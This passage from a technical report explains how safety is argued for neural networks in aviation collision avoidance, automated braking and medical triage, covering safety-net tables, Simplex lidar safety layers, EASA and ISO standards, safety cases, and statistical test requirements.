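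Only 14 of the 90 papers described a way of checking or protecting the system after deployment. Many of the others covered work only up to the first validation, so their systems may have had safeguards that the papers didn't mention. The most common safeguard, described in five papers, was a backup component that takes over when the main one fails. Such a backup changes what developers have to prove about the main component.

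### Checking every input of a small network

If a network has few possible inputs and a known right answer for each, developers can check every input. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did this for HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source relatives of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system. HCAS gives pilots advice on turning, and VCAS on climbing or descending. The right answers come from a large table listing the best advice for each combination of values such as distance and bearing. For ACAS Xu, such a table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, too much for current aircraft computers, so researchers train small networks to reproduce it.

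The method has four steps:

1. Train the networks on every entry in the table.
2. Run them on every entry again and compare their advice with the table's.
3. Store the right advice for each entry the networks get wrong in a second, smaller table, called the safety net.
4. In flight, round the measured values to the nearest entry, look it up in the safety net, and use the network only if the entry isn't there.

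HCAS has about 2.2 million entries, and its networks got 99.65 per cent of them right, so roughly 7,500 needed correction. VCAS has 36.5 million entries, of which about 810,000 needed correction. In both cases, the combined system gives the table's advice for every entry, however accurate the networks are. Testing on the training data is harmless here because the network will never receive any other inputs.

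The guarantee covers only the table's entries. HCAS uses 41 values for the bearing of the other aircraft. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and an aircraft at 4 degrees gets the advice for 0 degrees. Nobody has proved that this advice is right at 4 degrees, or that the table itself is right.

The experiment is also weak evidence that the networks save memory. The combined systems take up 4.76 MiB for HCAS and 222.83 MiB for VCAS, but a plain table that stored only the best advice, at one byte per entry, would need about 2 MiB and 35 MiB. Compression would matter more for the full ACAS Xu, which Christensen and colleagues estimate at about 1.2 billion entries for each part, but they didn't build a version of that size.

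This method doesn't work for the braking car's camera network, which has too many possible inputs and no table of right answers.

### Putting a simpler system beside a large network

Engineers can instead limit the harm that a large network's mistakes can do. In the Simplex architecture, a capable but unverified component does the work, and a simple, verified one takes over when the system approaches danger. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, apply this to obstacle detection. Their safety layer groups lidar points into objects by geometric rules, without a neural network. It is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

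*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the lidar and the settings of the program. If the network misses such an obstacle in the car's path, the safety layer brakes. The car must drive slowly enough to stop within the distance at which detection is guaranteed.

One team tested a safety layer for a driving network in the CARLA simulator, with ten runs per configuration. To simulate the network missing an obstacle, they replayed driving commands recorded on an empty road. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car crashed in every run without a safety layer and in none with one. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the car never crashed, but with an earlier version of the safety layer it finished only one run in ten because it braked for an obstacle it could have passed. The new version uses the lane markings detected by the network to tell which obstacles are in the way,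 and with it the car finished seven runs in ten.

The safety layer also has to perceive the world, but its task is easier because it only has to find solid objects, not decide which of them are pedestrians. Engineers can specify that task, and the formula gives the conditions under which the detector succeeds. However, the guaranteed detection range is short for low obstacles. If *k* is 0.02 and *b* is 0.1 metres, a standing child 1 metre tall is guaranteed to be detected at up to 45 metres, but a person lying on the road, 0.3 metres high, only at up to 10 metres. The car can stop within 10 metres only from speeds below about 45 km/h, even if its brakes act instantly. Bansal and colleagues also assume that obstacles stand still and that the lidar works properly, and they simulated only clear daylight. The guarantee therefore does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the lane in heavy rain.

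Letting the safety layer use the network's lane markings adds another risk. If the network misses an obstacle and also misplaces the lane, the safety layer may ignore the obstacle. Bansal and colleagues calculate the probability of danger in this case as

*f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃

Here *f*₁ is the probability that the wrong lane alone causes danger, *f*₂ is the same probability for the missed obstacle, and *f*₃ is the probability that the wrong lane misleads the safety layer. Without the lane markings, the probability of danger is *f*₁. With values of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5, it rises from 0.1 to about 0.5, although the team calls the increase marginal. They argue that a car with the wrong lane markings is unsafe anyway, and that lane detection is independent of obstacle detection. But if one network produces both outputs, as in their test car, glare could easily spoil both at once.

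### How aviation rules scale the evidence

Regulators also have to decide how much evidence to demand. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, told a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators that the effort should match the safety risk and how far people rely on the system. It distinguishes four levels of AI:

- Level 0 collects and analyses information without any link to decisions;
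- Level 1 assists a person;
- Level 2 acts automatically under human oversight;
- Level 3 operates with little or no human intervention.

A low level doesn't by itself make a system safe, because pilots may trust the system's output too much. EASA says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal situations.

EASA accepts that requirements for the whole aircraft may not fully determine how a learned component should behave. It therefore also wants evidence about how developers selected and labelled the data, trained the model and checked its performance on new inputs. EASA calls this learning assurance in its guidance. As one objective, it asks applicants for a numerical limit on the model's error on new inputs. According to Christensen and colleagues, EASA acknowledges in the same guidance that the limits from learning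 theory are usually too loose for large networks. An applicant using a large neural network to process camera images therefore has to argue that its test results are an adequate substitute.

None of this is binding yet. EASA describes the current guidance, issued in March 2024 for Levels 1 and 2, as a first set of usable objectives, not a definitive one. A proposed new issue, open for comments until 12 August, adds Level 3 (EASA, 2026). The formal rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act. A second proposal will fit the general framework into the rules for particular areas of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) gave 2026 as the planned date for this second proposal, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA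 was still moving towards such requirements in September 2026.

### Road vehicles and the safety case

ISO 26262 requires more rigorous methods where the risk is higher. Engineers rate each hazard by how often the situation arises, how well a driver could control it and how severe the harm would be (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019, *Safely Entering the Deep*). Together, the ratings give a level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous methods. The same camera network can therefore need a higher level in a driverless car than in one with an attentive driver. But some of the required methods, such as reviewing the source code, don't work for neural networks. After discussing this with Swedish automotive experts, Borg and colleagues recommend simulated tests of the whole system and a "safety cage", a protective layer similar to the one in the Simplex architecture.

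Newer documents fill some of the gaps. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a camera network works as designed but misses a pedestrian in glare. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components in road vehicles, including their data and training. UL 4600 applies to self-driving vehicles and centres on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

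None of the three specifies an error rate or a number of test miles that every perception system must achieve, so the manufacturer has to choose and justify its own criteria. For the braking car, the main claim might be that it is acceptably unlikely to hit a pedestrian in its operating domain. The two claims of a perception contract would support that claim. A proof about the controller would back the correctness claim, and tests of the network would back the conformance claim. The manufacturer also has to list the argument's assumptions, such as a dry road.

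Critics consider safety cases too weak because the manufacturer writes the argument and selects the evidence. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has warned that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because those involved assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway. Critics also say that the approach leaves too much to judgment, since two assessors can read the same argument and reach opposite conclusions.

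A fixed test would avoid some of these problems, but developers could train their networks to pass it, and no single test would suit both a motorway lorry and a city taxi. The criticism is strongest where a manufacturer sets its criteria after seeing the results. Setting the criteria in advance and giving an independent assessor the power to reject the argument would answer much of the criticism, though neither step helps with dangers nobody has thought of.

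### Three systems, four questions

The following selections are worked examples, and no standard prescribes the procedure used to make them. The questions about complexity, task and expected change correspond to factors in the ISO/IEC draft. The question about consequences is based on how EASA and ISO 26262 scale their requirements.

| | Runway centre-line tracking | Automatic braking | Chest X-ray triage |
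|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | one camera, a small network and a separate controller | camera network, lidar and controller in a fast closed loop | one network, no vehicle to control |
| Task | estimate a distance and an angle | find people and estimate how far away they are | put urgent images first |
| Consequence of failure | the aircraft leaves the runway at low speed | death or injury within a second or two | delayed treatment |
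| Expected change | new airports, worn paint, snow | new kinds of vehicle, weather, frequent updates | new scanners, different patients |

### Runway centre-line tracking

For a camera system that steers a taxiing aircraft along the runway with a pilot on board, a perception contract is a good basis for the safety case, because the network outputs only two numbers and instruments can measure both. The safety requirement could be Boeing's limit of 8 metres from the centreline.

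Tests then have to show that the network meets the contract. Accurate satellite positioning provides the ground truth, so nobody has to label images. If none of 2,995 independent runs violates the contract, the manufacturer can claim with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one run in 1,000 will contain a violation. Ten aircraft that each record four runs a day would take about 75 days to collect them. The recordings should come from many airports and include wet surfaces, low sun and worn paint.

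A Markov model of the kind used for TaxiNet can estimate how often several errors together would push the aircraft off the runway. Proofs about small changes in brightness are feasible for a small network, but they add little, because they don't cover snow or a half-repainted line. A runtime monitor is more useful because it can compare the camera's estimate with the satellite position and stop the aircraft if they disagree.

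One violation in 1,000 runs is still far too many for a critical aviation system. Catastrophic failures in aviation must usually have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour, and showing this by testing would take about 3 billion failure-free hours. The safety case therefore depends on the claim that a failure at taxiing speed isn't catastrophic because the pilot can brake in time. Supporting that claim requires trials with pilots, including some in which the aircraft drifts so slowly that the pilot may not notice. The claim would not hold for a system that steers during take-off.

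Christensen and colleagues cite work on a network that reads runway signs. That work showed that conventional aviation processes can accommodate some learned systems up to level C on a scale from A, the most critical, to E. They consider the standard methods insufficient for levels A and B.

### Automatic braking

The braking car needs more methods, because its task has no complete specification and its mistakes can kill:

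| Method | What it contributes to the safety case | What it leaves unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| A written rule for labelling | a definition of who counts as a pedestrian, including wheelchair users | cases that nobody thought of |
| A requirement derived from the braking distance | a clear pass or fail for each distance estimate | wet roads and moving pedestrians, unless engineers extend it |
| A proof about the controller | the car stops if the network meets the requirement | whether the network meets it |
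| A search in simulation, repeated in part on a test track | dangerous scenes that developers can fix before release | the failure rate on real streets |
| Independent encounters on real roads | an upper limit on the share of pedestrians missed | rare groups and conditions |
| A lidar safety layer | protection when the camera network misses a solid obstacle | low or moving obstacles, heavy rain |
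| A comparison of versions before each update | new errors that a better average would hide | errors that both versions make |

Road tests that show a low overall miss rate can leave the rate for a rare group uncertain. Suppose the tests include the 29,956 failure-free encounters needed to show a miss rate below one in 10,000. If one encounter in 500 involves a wheelchair user, only about 60 of the encounters do, which is enough to show only that the miss rate for wheelchair users is below about 5 per cent. Another 299 staged encounters without a failure would bring that limit below 1 per cent. The staged scenes would have to vary in place, light and type of wheelchair, because similar scenes would count as far fewer than 299 independent encounters.

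The manufacturer also has to limit needless braking, such as the stops that Bansal and colleagues' earlier safety layer made for an obstacle in the next lane. The safety layer should therefore brake only when it can't delay any longer, and the tests should count false alarms per kilometre as well as misses.

Even with all seven methods, the manufacturer can't show before release that the car will kill fewer people than human drivers do, because that would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving. The manufacturer can first release the car in a small operating domain and expand the domain as the evidence grows, but the safety case should state that this claim hasn't yet been shown.

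### Chest X-ray triage

A triage network moves suspicious images to the front of the queue, but a radiologist still reads every image and makes the diagnosis. Suppose 200 images are waiting, ten of them show something urgent, and each takes three minutes to read. In random order, an urgent image is finished after about five hours on average. A network that detects 90 per cent of urgent cases and correctly clears 90 per cent of the others flags 28 images, nine of them urgent. Those nine are now finished after about 44 minutes on average. The urgent image that the network misses is finished after about 5 hours and 44 minutes on average, 42 minutes later than without the network.

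The most important evidence is a test on the hospital's own images, with later scans or treatment records confirming the urgent cases where possible. At the same share of urgent cases, 6,000 images would include about 300, enough to estimate a detection rate of 90 per cent to within about 3.4 percentage points. The hospital should analyse the results separately for each scanner and for groups such as children, although the estimates will be less certain because these samples are smaller.

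This test can't show whether patients are treated sooner. Three of the seven medical papers in Myllyaho and colleagues' review used model-centred validation, which would miss the effect on waiting times. The hospital could first run the network without changing the queue, to find faults in the connection to its scanners, and then compare waiting times in a trial. After that, it should regularly check a sample of the unflagged images and repeat the test when it buys a scanner. A change control plan can cover retraining. Simulation adds little here because the network's output doesn't determine its next input, and formal proofs add little because few of the changes that matter can be written as a small set of images.

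The trial might not show whether radiologists read unflagged images less carefully once they trust the network, and rare diseases may not appear in the test. The evidence also applies only while somebody reads every image. If the hospital later stopped reading the unflagged ones, one urgent patient in ten would go undiagnosed instead of waiting 42 minutes longer.
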